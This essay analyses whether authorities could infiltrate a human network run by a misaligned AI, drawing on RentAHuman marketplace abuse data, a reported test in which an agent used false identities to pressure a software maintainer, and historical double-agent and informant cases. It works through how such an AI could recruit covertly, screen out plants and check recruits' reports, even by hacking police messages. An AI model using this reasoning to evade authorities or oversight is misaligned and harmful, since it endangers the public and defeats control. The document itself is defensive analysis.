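# Could authorities infiltrate a network of people recruited by an AI?

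## What would an AI-recruited network look like, and how could authorities get inside it?

Infiltration means placing someone inside a group who secretly works for its opponents. Police forces have long done this to criminal gangs and extremist movements, and intelligence services have done it to one another. It works because covert groups have to recruit people without being sure whom they really work for. Since early 2026, software has been able to hire strangers through public websites, which raises the possibility of a covert group organised by software.

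This section considers networks organised by a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Such a system could write, talk, run programs and move money online, but it could not collect a parcel, plug in a machine or enter a building that requires an employee's badge. It would also face legal obstacles, since banks and currency exchanges require people to show an identity document, and often a live face, to open an account. The AI could try to get around these limits by paying people to do physical tasks and to let it use their legal identities.

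Here, the recruiter is the person, service or AI that finds people, persuades or pays them, and gives them tasks. Once the work has begun, the recruiter is usually called a handler. A recruit is anyone who has agreed to work for the recruiter, knowingly or not. The definition includes people who don't know they are working for an AI because the easiest way for a program to hide what it is would be to hire people somewhere nobody asks who the employer is.

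### A marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, comes close to being such a place. People post profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. A requester posts a task and a price, workers apply, and the site holds the money in escrow until the requester approves the result. The requester can be a person using the web page or a program using either an API (an interface that lets one program operate another) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The company claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, in December 2026.

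Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every listing that the site showed publicly on February 20, 2026. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, since one listing can hire hundreds of people for the same errand. Identifiers on the listings showed that 47 had come through MCP, 52 through the API, and 204 through the web page. The researchers call MCP and the API programmatic channels, which together accounted for 99 listings (32.7%). The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about a million dollars each.

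Two coders then read all 303 listings independently and marked those that raised a security concern. They agreed closely (kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and sorted the suspicious listings into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | What a requester wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | New email and phone accounts in bulk |
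| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Someone to pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographs with GPS data; phone calls to check facts |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Hundreds of people to follow one account |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | "Assistance" from someone with telecoms skills |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Sign-ups at currency exchanges, identity check included |

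A misaligned AI would lack several of these things. One requester offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform. Another wanted a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. An account named "Clawdia", connected through MCP, asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. That errand is harmless, but a similar listing could send a worker to any door with any object.

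Workers had no reliable way to know whether a person or a program was employing them. The site's requester-type field read "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels. Display names didn't help, since one account used three. Workers also saw only their own task. Mehta and Deshkumar sketch a hypothetical scheme in which one worker opens accounts, a second speaks for the invented person who owns them, and neither knows the other exists. State services already commission sabotage in a similar way from low-level agents, who are hired cheaply, often through Telegram, for one or a few jobs.

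The site could have filtered out much of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, including one that catches requests to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, and ran them over the same listings. The rules flagged 52, of which the researchers counted 51 as abusive and one as harmless. This result is weaker than it seems because they wrote the rules after labelling the listings and then tested them on those same listings, so the single false alarm doesn't show how the rules would do on new data. The six classes also add up to only 35 listings, and the researchers don't explain the gap between 35 and 51. They concede that a careful requester could evade the rules by rewording a listing.

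### How much of this was autonomous?

The share is probably small, though nobody has measured it directly. An observer can tell from a programmatic channel that a program delivered the listing, but not who decided that the job needed doing.

The February data contains good signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. One pipeline told workers to phone a public library, check its opening hours and send the answer to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, which looks more like a software error than a request from a person. But a person using a script could produce all of this. Mehta and Deshkumar count an agent with misaligned goals as "partially observed" based on the Barcelona errand and a coding assistant that seemed to be outsourcing parts of its work. Neither case is close to misalignment in the sense used here, and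 the researchers could not rule out a person behind either account.

Reporters who looked into the bots tended to find people behind them. In Futurism's *Liberation Day*, a bot that had hired a man to return a lobster to the sea had human handlers, who also dealt with his complaint about not being paid. The hiring agent usually works for a company or a developer who connected it to the site, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, a WIRED reporter offered himself for hire for two days at $5 an hour, and no bot approached him. He applied for jobs instead, earned nothing, and found that every task was advertising for AI start-ups. One agent did send him ten messages in a day about delivering flowers.

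The supply of workers has also far exceeded the work available. In its first days the site claimed 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* describes how, within a week, people looking for jobs had overrun the board meant for agents. In the February data, requesters had filled under 1% of the places on offer.

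A later count supports this. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from May 31, 2026, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 72 (about 9%) had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and they came from 20 display names. The 9% is not comparable with February's 32.7%, because the February figure is based on the technical channel and the May figure on unverified labels assigned by users or the platform. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review of AI agents, treats the February findings as early and calls for replication on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from them.

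The clearest case of an AI agent pressuring a stranger under false names comes from a test. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent in a cyber evaluation had invented several online identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off safety filters, and it could not yet tell when the agent understood that its targets were real.

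As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a misaligned AI running a covert network of human recruits. In its August report, AISI saw "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Kenneth Yeo Yaoren (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, a study of extremism, found no evidence of anyone using chatbots in an organised way to radicalise people, although he expects AI agents to start seeking out and courting vulnerable people. The lack of known cases is some evidence that no such network exists, but maybe not much, because recruits who can't tell that they work for a program can't report it.

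Yeo would ban AI agents from making first contact with people. That might hamper an AI that sends unsolicited messages, but on a job board the worker makes first contact, so the rule as stated would still allow the cheapest way to recruit.

### Three ways in

A plant is anyone inside the network who works for the authorities. A plant may be an undercover officer, who is employed by the authorities and uses a false identity, or an informant, a private person who reports to the authorities under their own identity and is usually a real member of the network. Authorities can get inside the network in three ways, two of which use a plant.

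Authorities can have someone join as a recruit. On an open marketplace, an officer can easily create a profile and apply, but being chosen is harder. The median listing in the February data drew 29 applications, so a single officer might wait a long time, and an agency would do better to submit many applicants. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the May listings required some proof of identity and 37.1% required a photograph as evidence. An undercover officer would need a false identity that passes the identity check, but could easily take the photograph and share it with the agency without the requester learning of it from the photograph.

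They can turn an existing recruit. Here the authorities find someone who already works for the network, perhaps through a bank's report or an arrest, and persuade that person to inform. The recruit brings a real name and a record of completed jobs, which no officer can easily fake. In an ideological movement turning someone means overcoming loyalty. Someone who took $25 to make phone calls has little loyalty to overcome, and may be horrified to learn what the calls were for. The drawback is that such a person may know next to nothing. (Espionage has a narrower term, double agent, for an agent whom one intelligence service believes it runs while another service controls him.)

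Authorities can also take the recruiter's place, either by gaining control of the account through which the AI gives orders or by imitating the AI well enough that recruits obey them. The finding that seemed most worrying in the February study helps them here, because workers who cannot tell a program from a person also cannot tell when a police officer is posing as the program. An AI could try to prevent this with passwords or cryptographic signatures, but it would then be asking casual workers to do something no ordinary employer asks of them.

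How much plants matter depends on how many there are and how many get past the recruiter. The plant share, p, is the fraction of a network's members who are plants. Screening is any test the recruiter uses to try to reject them, and it has two error-related measures: the share of plants it catches and the share of genuine applicants it wrongly rejects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply and 50 are plants, so p would be 5% if the recruiter took everyone. A test that catches 60% of plants and wrongly rejects 20% of genuine applicants leaves 20 plants among 780 people. This lowers p to about 2.6%, but the recruiter also loses 190 genuine applicants. If it then picks 30 of the 780 at random, the chance that at least one is a plant is 1 − (1 − 0.026)^30, or roughly 54%, compared with 79% without the test. Moderate screening therefore helps less than one might hope when the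 network needs many people, and the chance of keeping plants out depends directly on how well language models detect lies.

### Three uses of access

The least intrusive way to use a plant is to have them watch and report what instructions they receive and when and how they are paid. If the recruits are strangers who each have one errand, a single plant sees only a small part of the operation, and whoever reads the reports has to guess its purpose from pieces that look innocent. The marketplace has the listings, accounts and escrow payments together, so a court order to the company might reveal more than a dozen plants would. That advantage disappears once the recruiter moves its people to private messages.

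Authorities can also use plants to feed the recruiter chosen information, true or false. An AI without a body would be very vulnerable to this because it would depend on workers to tell it whether a building is open or a parcel has arrived. The library pipeline in the February data apparently accepted such answers with no person checking them. A careful recruiter could send three workers to the same place and compare their reports, but it would have to pay all three, and the comparison would still fail if the authorities controlled two of them.

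The last use is to break the network up by arresting or warning recruits, closing accounts and freezing payments. If a human runs the network, the arrests can end it. A misaligned AI would lose some workers and money, but it could post the same listings under a new name that afternoon, to a pool of several hundred thousand profiles. Unless the authorities also find the computers it runs on, or whoever is paying for them, the AI will keep running and will be short of workers only for a while.

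## How often have intelligence services been fooled about their own agents?

An AI that hires strangers would face a problem that intelligence services have had for at least a century, which is that their recruits may secretly work for an opponent. In six well-known cases, by the usual accounts, an opponent controlled all or nearly all of the agents that a service or exile movement believed it had in a country. The plant share, p, would have been close to 100% in these networks, and in most of them it stayed that high for years.

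### An invented resistance movement

The oldest case is the Trust, an operation that the Soviet secret police (the Cheka, later the GPU) ran from about 1922 to 1927 against Russians who had fled after the civil war. The operation centred on the Monarchist Association of Central Russia, supposedly an underground movement that had penetrated the Soviet government and would soon overthrow it. *The Trust* (Roth, 2025) explains that historians disagree about whether the police invented the association or took over a real one. An informal CIA compilation from 1969, which the agency's deputy director later sent to a researcher (Gates, 1988), argues that the association was real at first, because former Tsarist officials were too suspicious to join a fake one.

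The association's main envoy, Alexander Yakushev, was an official whom the police had arrested and forced to work for them. He told exiles abroad that Russia was already shedding communism and that attacks from outside would only rally people around the Bolsheviks. Another envoy put the membership at about 400. According to the 1969 compilation, his contacts in Estonia accepted the whole story and passed it to their leaders in Berlin by open mail. In the letters that followed, the exiles revealed the strength and location of their military units. From 1923 the Trust also cultivated the Polish, British, Estonian and Finnish intelligence services.

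Some people saw the warning signs. The intelligence chief of General Wrangel, the most influential exile commander, asked Yakushev how such a large conspiracy could survive in a country full of police agents. Wrangel's political adviser thought Yakushev's story too well rehearsed. The police could answer such doubts with favours only they could arrange. When an exile representative in Helsinki hesitated, Yakushev got the man's brother out of Russia. A month later Sidney Reilly, a famous British spy, crossed the border at a point the Trust had arranged, and nobody in the West saw him again.

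The operation ended in April 1927, when Eduard Opperput, a police agent who had managed the association's money, fled to Finland and announced that Soviet intelligence had controlled it throughout. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emigre Anti-Putin Opposition Risks Becoming Victim of a New Trust Operation* says the Soviets almost certainly arranged this exposure themselves, which discredited every exile who had believed in the movement.

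The historian Richard Spence, whose work Roth summarises, thinks Soviet writers exaggerated the Trust's success from the 1960s onwards. Police files from the time describe a shortage of resources, and Spence believes that Reilly put no faith in the Trust. Roth answers that the deception didn't need to convince everyone, since Reilly and Boris Savinkov, another exile whom the police lured home, both had doubts and went anyway. Roth's answer seems right about the harm the Trust did, but there is still no usable number, because the only membership figure came from the people running the deception.

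### Two wartime radio deceptions

During the Second World War, British intelligence caught German agents in Britain and had some of them keep transmitting under British direction. J.C. Masterman, who led the Double Cross system, later claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". His claim covers the whole system but doesn't include a count of agents.

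Better numbers are available for France. Cowden's *OSS Double-Agent Operations in World War II* describes how American officers learned the British method and applied it to radio agents whom the Germans had left behind as they retreated. By spring 1945 the Americans were running 15 controlled agents in France and Germany, and French intelligence was running others. The officers concluded in their own history that no more than two or three German radio agents had spied for any length of time without falling under Allied control. If those figures are right, the Allies controlled at least 15 of about 18 agents, or five in six, and including the French-run agents would raise the share.

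The Germans had reasons to doubt their agents in France. Juan Frutos, who reported from the harbour at Cherbourg, could not describe troop movements that anyone in the town could see, because an Allied committee refused to release the facts. His messages grew longer and more evasive, which alarmed his American handlers. German officers rated the reports from France as low in quality, but interrogations after the war indicated that they never suspected their agents had changed sides. In February 1945 they awarded one of the agents the Iron Cross. The deception lasted until the German service disbanded and the war ended.

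The Germans had meanwhile done the same to the British in the Netherlands. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which armed resistance groups in occupied Europe, dropped a radio operator named Huub Lauwers there in November 1941. The Germans caught him on March 6, 1942, and nine days later they had him transmit to London. According to Time's *Operation North Pole*, Lauwers said his instructions were to garble every 16th letter, so a message without errors would mean he was a prisoner. He left the errors out. Malcher's *Dutch Resistance 1941-43* recounts that London overlooked or ignored the warning and asked where to drop the next agent.

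For about 18 months SOE's Dutch section believed it had 62 underground networks with around 420 members, but the Germans were capturing its parachutists as they landed, more than 50 in all. The Germans were still operating 11 radio circuits with London in November 1943, according to papers a German intelligence officer gave the British, which the CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964) summarises.

The test worked here, but the people reading the result disregarded it. The economist Hugh Van Der Mandele suggests "tunnel vision" as the explanation, meaning a reluctance to consider alternatives to one's preferred line of thought, and notes that SOE's Dutch section was not the only one to miss signs of captured radios. He also points out that SOE had few other successes before March 1943, which would have made a large Dutch network hard to give up. The deception collapsed after two prisoners escaped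 and reached Switzerland. In April 1944 Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, sent a final message complaining that London was trying to do business in the Netherlands without his assistance.

### Cuba and East Germany

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected by driving from Czechoslovakia to Vienna. *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, by Anderson and Van Atta, reported that he told the Americans that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was a double agent. Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst, later put the number of double agents at about four dozen. Coffey (2012), reviewing Latell's book *Castro's Secrets*, explains that Cuba turned some CIA agents after discovering them and sent others for the CIA to recruit. If Cuban officers learned that the CIA was interested in someone in a third country, they tried to reach that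 person first.

The Cuban government responded to the defection with a television series in July 1987 that showed American diplomats in the woods outside Havana picking up bags and leaving equipment behind. Ten double agents then held a press conference and displayed radios that they said the CIA had given them, hidden in a briefcase, a picnic basket and toolboxes. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reported that one of them said he had received a CIA commendation medal, so the agency does not seem to have suspected him.

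Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian, counts 27 false agents in the Cuban broadcasts, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. That count is more reliable than the four dozen because the CIA could compare the names and equipment with its own files. Many of Latell's new claims rest on Aspillaga, and Kirkus Reviews (2012) warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate them. A former American counterintelligence expert told the Miami Herald in 1987 that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major intelligence officer. Neither Aspillaga nor Latell said how many agents had stayed loyal to the CIA, so "nearly every" is one man's estimate.

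Fischer believes the CIA's failure in East Germany was total. Markus Wolf, the country's foreign intelligence chief, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent who had worked there had either been a double agent from the start or become one. In one operation, Wolf identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent him double agents. The Washington Free Beacon gives no separate count for East Germany, but Fischer's total for Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union is nearly 100 double agents. Subtracting the Cubans would leave about 50 for East Germany and the Soviet Union.

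Wolf could count only the agents his own service had found, so his memoirs would omit any spy who escaped him. The agreement of former CIA leaders is better evidence, because the agency would have known about a genuine agent he had missed. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the agency, said the deception had lasted more than 20 years, and Robert Gates conceded that double agents had duped the agency in both countries. The agency might still have kept quiet to protect a genuine agent.

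According to Fischer, the warning sign was what the agents failed to report. The CIA had no advance notice of the Berlin Wall in 1961, and in 1989 it learned from cable television that the wall was coming down. The East German state then collapsed, which ended the deception.

### How controlled agents confirm one another

Checking one agent's report against another's works only if the second agent is free to disagree. When the Germans asked Frutos, a controlled agent, about the nets that protected merchant ships from torpedoes, British-run agents were already sending false statistics on the same subject, so Frutos sent figures that matched. Two other controlled agents helped exaggerate the number of Allied troops in southern France. One reported troop movements, and the other, who was badly placed to see them, supported him by reporting nothing that contradicted him.

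Cowden writes that having agents in so many French cities also persuaded the Germans that they had enough, so they spent their effort on servicing a network the Allies controlled rather than looking elsewhere. When they did send a new agent, the Allies usually learned of it from the controlled agents' radio traffic or from decrypted German messages.

Visiting in person does not protect against deception if the opponent controls the visit. Vasily Shulgin, a prominent exile journalist, entered Russia with the Trust's help in December 1925 to search for his missing son. The people he met convinced him that a national revival was under way. He wrote a book about it and let the Trust edit it before publication. To readers abroad he must have looked like an independent witness. After Opperput's defection, he had to publish a postscript admitting that the GPU had fooled him.

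The Soviets were still using controlled agents to vouch for one another sixty years later. In May 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer of the KGB (the GPU's successor), approached the CIA's Moscow station chief on a night train and offered to spy. He warned that the KGB was about to send the CIA a series of false volunteers. The KGB sent them over the following months, and each one made Zhomov look more reliable. To protect him, the CIA pretended to believe them, which took up most of the station's time. Zhomov also handed over an accurate list of agents the CIA had recently lost, with a false explanation of how the KGB had caught them. Alexander Orleans, writing in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), reconstructs the case from published sources.

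Zhomov's CIA handlers had personal reasons not to press him. Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, described officers who refused to believe that an opponent controlled their agents, "particularly when promotions were involved". When counterintelligence staff wanted to ask Zhomov hard questions, some managers worried that this would "make him mad". Fischer also blames careerism and the CIA's dependence on volunteers, whom an opponent can easily supply.

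The CIA also had very little to check Zhomov's story against. Redmond notes that a service working in a place like Moscow often has no other source on an agent. Eventually a KGB defector who knew Zhomov said he was happily married, though Zhomov had given his failing marriage as a reason for spying. This didn't settle whether he was genuine. In 1990 the five people at headquarters with access to the case took a straw poll after each exchange with him, and a majority judged him genuine only about half the time. The CIA finally offered to smuggle him out of the country that July, but he didn't come.

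### The agents who were genuine

Cases like these are easy to find because the services that did the fooling had reason to publicize them. Cuba put its double agents on television, Wolf and Masterman wrote books, and Soviet writers produced semi-fictional accounts of the Trust. A genuine agent who is never caught may stay secret forever.

Western services also had genuine agents in Moscow in the same decades. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, passed secrets to the British and Americans in the early 1960s. Adolf Tolkachev, an electronics researcher, gave the CIA information on Soviet radar until his arrest in 1985. In June of that year Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet citizens working for the United States. The KGB promised him $2 million and then built an elaborate deception, including Zhomov, to hide where it had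 got the names. It is hard to see why the KGB would have done this if it already controlled those agents.

The blog post *Well that was fast…* (2016) quotes an article in which Fischer says he believes Tolkachev was a double agent. Fischer compares him with another seller of radar secrets, whom Soviet and East German sources have confirmed was a double agent. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a service that wanted its false agents to be believed would model them on real ones. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, soon published transcripts of a Politburo discussion about Tolkachev. Even if Fischer is right about Tolkachev, that doesn't cast doubt on the agents whom Ames betrayed.

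The CIA once had something close to a rule that every Soviet volunteer was false, and it worked badly. James Angleton, the agency's counterintelligence chief until 1974, had worked on double agents during the war. The historian Timothy Naftali, whom Cowden cites, thinks this experience led Angleton to believe that the Soviets could run the same kind of deception as the Allies had. In 1971 the CIA officer Burton Gerber reviewed the sources Angleton had condemned and concluded that most were probably genuine. Angleton may have caught many plants, but he also rejected a large share of genuine recruits. This is an example of the selection effect, because he based a general rule on a spectacular success.

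### What rate can anyone state?

| Network | Controlled | Out of how many | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust | No count | About 400 members, by its own claim | About 5 years | An agent's flight to Finland |
| German agents in Britain | Effectively all, by Masterman's claim | No count | Most of the war | End of the war |
| German radio agents in France | At least 15 | About 18, leaving out French-run agents | Under a year | End of the war |
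| SOE in the Netherlands | More than 50 captured agents | About 420 people, as London believed | 2 years | Two prisoners' escape |
| CIA in Cuba | 27 on television; about 48 by Latell's count | Unknown | More than 20 years | A defection |
| CIA in East Germany | All, by Wolf's claim | Unknown | More than 20 years | Collapse of the state |

Only the French row yields a fraction, and it describes one country for part of one war. Other figures don't yield one either. The CIA admitted in 1995 that over eight years it had issued 35 reports based on double agents and 60 based on suspected ones, but these counts mean little without the number of reports from sound sources. In a book that a CIA reviewer calls *The Secret Road*, Paul Blackstock counted 192 people whom the Soviets arrested as spies in 1927, but nobody can say how many of them actually were spies.

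The famous cases could lead readers to greatly overestimate the share of agents that opponents controlled. Suppose a hypothetical service has equal numbers of agents in 40 countries, and opponents control all of them in five countries and 5% of them in the other 35. The overall share is about 17%, but someone who had read only about the five disasters would put it at 100%. Undiscovered deceptions create a bias in the other direction, because the networks involved look healthy.

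The record doesn't support a general rate, but it does support the claim that p can approach 100% and stay there for decades when the opponent's police control the territory and the recruiter has no source inside the opposing service. This outcome isn't inevitable, since the genuine agents in Moscow worked under much the same conditions.

### Would an AI have an independent check?

The British had such a check in the Second World War. They could read encrypted German messages, a source known as ULTRA that no captured agent could tamper with, and so they learned how German officers rated each agent.

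An AI with many weak sources would have part of this. It could check directly whether an account had opened or a payment had arrived, and it could compare a worker's photograph of a building with satellite images or a public webcam. Because these checks wouldn't pass through its recruits, it would be better placed than SOE's Dutch section, which got much of its news over radios the Germans controlled. A program could also automatically reject any message that lacked a required code, whereas London's staff let such messages pass. The AI would have no promotion at stake, but if it urgently needed someone inside a building, it would have its own reason to accept a doubtful recruit.

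But the AI would mostly learn from these checks whether a recruit had done the work, and a plant can do the work. Zhomov, for example, gave an accurate warning about false volunteers and an accurate list of lost agents. To learn whom a recruit reports to, the AI would need something closer to ULTRA, such as secret access to police messages. An AI that was good at hacking might get that access, so authorities who planned to infiltrate its network would be wise to keep their plans off any system it could reach.

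Tests based on past behaviour can also stop working. Gerber's review found no case in which the KGB had used one of its own staff officers as bait, and many in the CIA came to treat this as a rule. The KGB then sent Zhomov, a staff officer. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told the KGB about the rule. In March 1989 a Cuban officer asked the East German secret police how the CIA vetted agents and how to train double agents to get past the vetting, according to Stasi files that García Vázquez (2018) describes. Anyone who applied for an AI's jobs often enough could study its tests in the same way.

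Hiring more people would help the AI only if the authorities had to reach each of them separately. If the police controlled the account through which the AI gave its orders, they could make thirty workers' reports agree as easily as three. An AI that grew more confident with every matching report would then be like the Germans in France, who saw the breadth of their network as a reason to trust it.

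## How many members of an infiltrated organisation were informants?

Better numbers exist for two American organisations that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the federal police and domestic intelligence agency, infiltrated in the 1950s and 1960s. The usual estimates are that about one in six members of the Communist Party and one in five members of the Ku Klux Klan, a violent white supremacist movement, were informants. The Communist figure comes from a single former agent, and the Klan figure is probably about three times too high.

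### The Communist Party

In 1962 Jack Levine, a former FBI agent, wrote about the bureau in the American magazine The Nation. Time reported his claim that nearly 1,500 of the US Communist Party's 8,500 members, or about 17%, were FBI informants. Time added that the FBI would have been the party's largest single financial supporter, since members had to pay dues. Levine predicted that informants would soon completely control the party.

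Levine resigned from the bureau after 11 months because he couldn't tolerate the policies of its director, J. Edgar Hoover, as he recalled in *Jack Levine ’55 vs. J. Edgar Hoover*. Kempton (1962), in *The Apostate Levine*, also remarked on how short his service was. It isn't clear how such a junior agent would have learned a national total. The claim that the party was full of Hoover's own informants also suited Levine's argument that Hoover exaggerated the Communist threat. In his favour, Levine had already described the informant programme to Justice Department officials, who could have checked it.

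The FBI's own papers give only partial counts, so they don't contradict Levine. *Senate Select Committee Request* (Shaheen, 1975) forwarded a set of these papers that a Senate committee wanted declassified. In them, Hoover told the incoming attorney general, Robert Kennedy, in January 1961 that the bureau was using more than 50 informants in "strategic positions" to keep the party quarrelling. He also wrote that about 100 informants had been available as witnesses in prosecutions since 1948.

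Later national totals raise more doubt. The Church Committee (1975), the Senate inquiry that had asked for those papers, heard that the FBI had 1,731 domestic intelligence informants in 1971 and 1,040 in June 1975. These totals covered every group the bureau was watching but left out up to 7,000 "ghetto informants", who reported on the mood of Black neighbourhoods. If Levine was right, the FBI had nearly as many informants in one small party in 1962 as it had across all its targets in 1971. That is possible, because the party was a main target in 1962. But he may have included what the bureau called confidential sources, such as bank officers and telephone company employees, who were unpaid and did not have to belong to the party. One in six is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and more likely too high than too low.

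A national share could also hide large local differences. By 1967 the party had only three members left in Washington, D.C., according to an account of the FBI's work there in The New York Review of Books. The local FBI squad still had three informants who knew former members, and it used them to check where the former members lived and worked.

### The Klan

The one-in-five figure comes from a hearing of the same committee on December 2, 1975. Senator Richard Schweiker told James Adams, a senior FBI official, that he believed about 2,000 of the Klan's roughly 10,000 members in 1965 were informants, as were 70% of that year's new members. He wasn't sure whether these were FBI figures or estimates. Adams answered that the 2,000 included informants on all "racial matters", and that when the bureau tried to reconstruct the Klan share, it got around 6%. MuckRock's *FBI leadership claimed Bureau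 was "almost powerless" against KKK* gives the one-fifth figure in its headline, but later reports Adams's correction.

A 1965 document supports Adams. On September 2, Hoover wrote to the attorney general that the bureau was operating nearly 2,000 "informants and sources" on racial matters, but he did not say that all of them were in the Klan. Schweiker, or whoever supplied his figures, seems to have divided this total by the number of Klan members.

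The figure of 10,000 members is also uncertain. In December 1967 the FBI estimated that 14 Klan organisations had about 14,000 members, of whom about 10,000 belonged to the largest, the United Klans of America. Even if all 2,000 informants had been Klansmen, they would have made up only 14% of the larger total. The 70% claim is harder to test because Adams didn't address it. Hoover wrote in his letter that the bureau had gained more than two informants a day over the previous year, but this figure again covers all racial matters. Some of these informants were surely existing Klansmen whom the FBI had turned, so they would not have counted as new members.

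Adams's 6% has its own weaknesses. He gave it from memory ten years after the event, to senators who were criticising the bureau for using too many informants, and he didn't say how many people it represented. It would mean 600 informants if the Klan had 10,000 members, or 840 if it had 14,000. It is still the better figure, because it is at least an attempt to count informants in the Klan.

### The chance that a group contains a plant

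These shares matter most to someone who is planning a crime with a few other members and wants to know whether one of them is a plant. If a share p of members are plants, a member picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, and n such members are all genuine with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is a plant is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/6 and five members, that is 1 − (5/6)^5, or about 60%.

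| People in the group | p = 6% (Adams) | p = 1/6 (close to Levine) | p = 20% (Schweiker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 46% | 84% | 89% |
| 30 | 84% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A group is more likely than not to include an informant once it has four members at Levine's rate, or 12 at Adams's.

The formula assumes that plants are spread through the organisation at random, so that finding one member to be genuine tells you nothing about the next. Real plants may cluster or be spread deliberately, and this can matter more than p itself. Take an imaginary organisation of 1,200 people in 240 groups of five, with 200 plants, so that p is 1/6. If the authorities place one plant in each group until they run out, 83% of the groups contain one. If the plants all end up together in 40 groups, only 17% do. (How much small groups protect an organisation is the subject of the next section.)

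The FBI probably had too few informants in the small "action squads" where Klansmen planned much of their violence. In 1967 it described penetrating these squads as perhaps one of its most difficult accomplishments. An informant who attended only ordinary meetings would add to the FBI's count but would not hear about a planned bombing. However, the FBI had more informants among the Klan's leaders than it would have had if its informants were a random sample of members. By September 1965 it had informants in all 14 Klan groups, and some held leading positions in seven of them.

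### Gary Thomas Rowe

The formula also gives only the chance that a plant is present, not the chance that anyone acts on what the plant reports. The case of the Klan's best-known informant shows how much the two can differ.

The FBI recruited Gary Thomas Rowe, a former Marine, to join the Klan in Birmingham, Alabama, where he informed from about 1960 to 1965. According to his sworn testimony to the Church Committee, his first instructions were to stay out of any violence. He reported on the open meetings, where nobody discussed violence. His FBI contact complained that he was missing what was going on, so Rowe got closer to a group that stayed behind after the meetings and began to take part in its attacks. He said agents told him that the law required them to forbid this, but that they understood he had to do it and they needed the information.

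In 1961 the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, were on their way to Birmingham, where the police had promised the Klan 15 minutes without interference. Rowe testified that he warned the FBI about three weeks before the riders arrived. Klansmen beat them badly with clubs, chains and baseball bats, and someone cut Rowe's throat in the fighting. After about 16 minutes a policeman ran up and told him that their time was up. Nobody was arrested. When Rowe asked the FBI why it had done nothing, he was told that it was an investigating agency, and that the police it would have reported the plan to had helped arrange it.

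Adams told the senators that the FBI had been "almost powerless to act". Its agents could not make arrests at the scene without evidence of a conspiracy, and no federal law covered attackers acting alone until 1968. He said bureau files showed that it had passed Rowe's warnings to the police every time, but he admitted that some local officers were taking part in Klan violence. He denied that the bureau had encouraged informants to join in. MuckRock notes that both Rowe and the agent in charge contradicted him.

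The claim of powerlessness is only partly convincing, because the federal government had other means. The attorney general eventually sent 500 marshals south to protect civil rights marchers. But that claim does explain why information alone achieved so little in Birmingham. The FBI had informants in both Birmingham and Richmond, but only the Richmond police acted against the Klan. The bureau had won the cooperation of Virginia's governor, and when it learned that Klansmen planned to burn crosses in Richmond, it told the local authorities, who arrested five of them.

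Rowe was also in the car in March 1965 when Klansmen shot and killed Viola Liuzzo, a white woman from Detroit who had joined the civil rights march at Selma. His testimony helped convict three men of conspiracy in federal court.

### What informants did to the organisations

Informants have to make themselves useful to stay in an organisation. Rowe belonged to the Klan's own intelligence unit, and he gave the Klan and the FBI much the same reports on civil rights groups. Mary Jo Cook, whom the FBI paid about $300 a month to inform on Vietnam Veterans Against the War in 1973 and 1974, told the Church Committee that she could attend the group's national meetings only as an elected representative, so she had to become one of its local leaders. When a large share of members are informants, an organisation can have more workers than it would otherwise, and some of its most reliable workers can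 be informants.

In August 1956 the FBI began a programme that used informants more destructively against the Communist Party, and it later extended the programme to the Klan. It trained selected party informants to start arguments over the Soviet invasion of Hungary and Stalin's reputation. Hoover said that many of these informants rose to higher positions in the process. The FBI also anonymously mailed anti-communist literature to members who seemed likely to leave. Hoover reported growing disillusionment and defections, but the party was already splitting over the Soviet leader Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin that February, and Hoover's papers don't show how much of the damage was due to the FBI.

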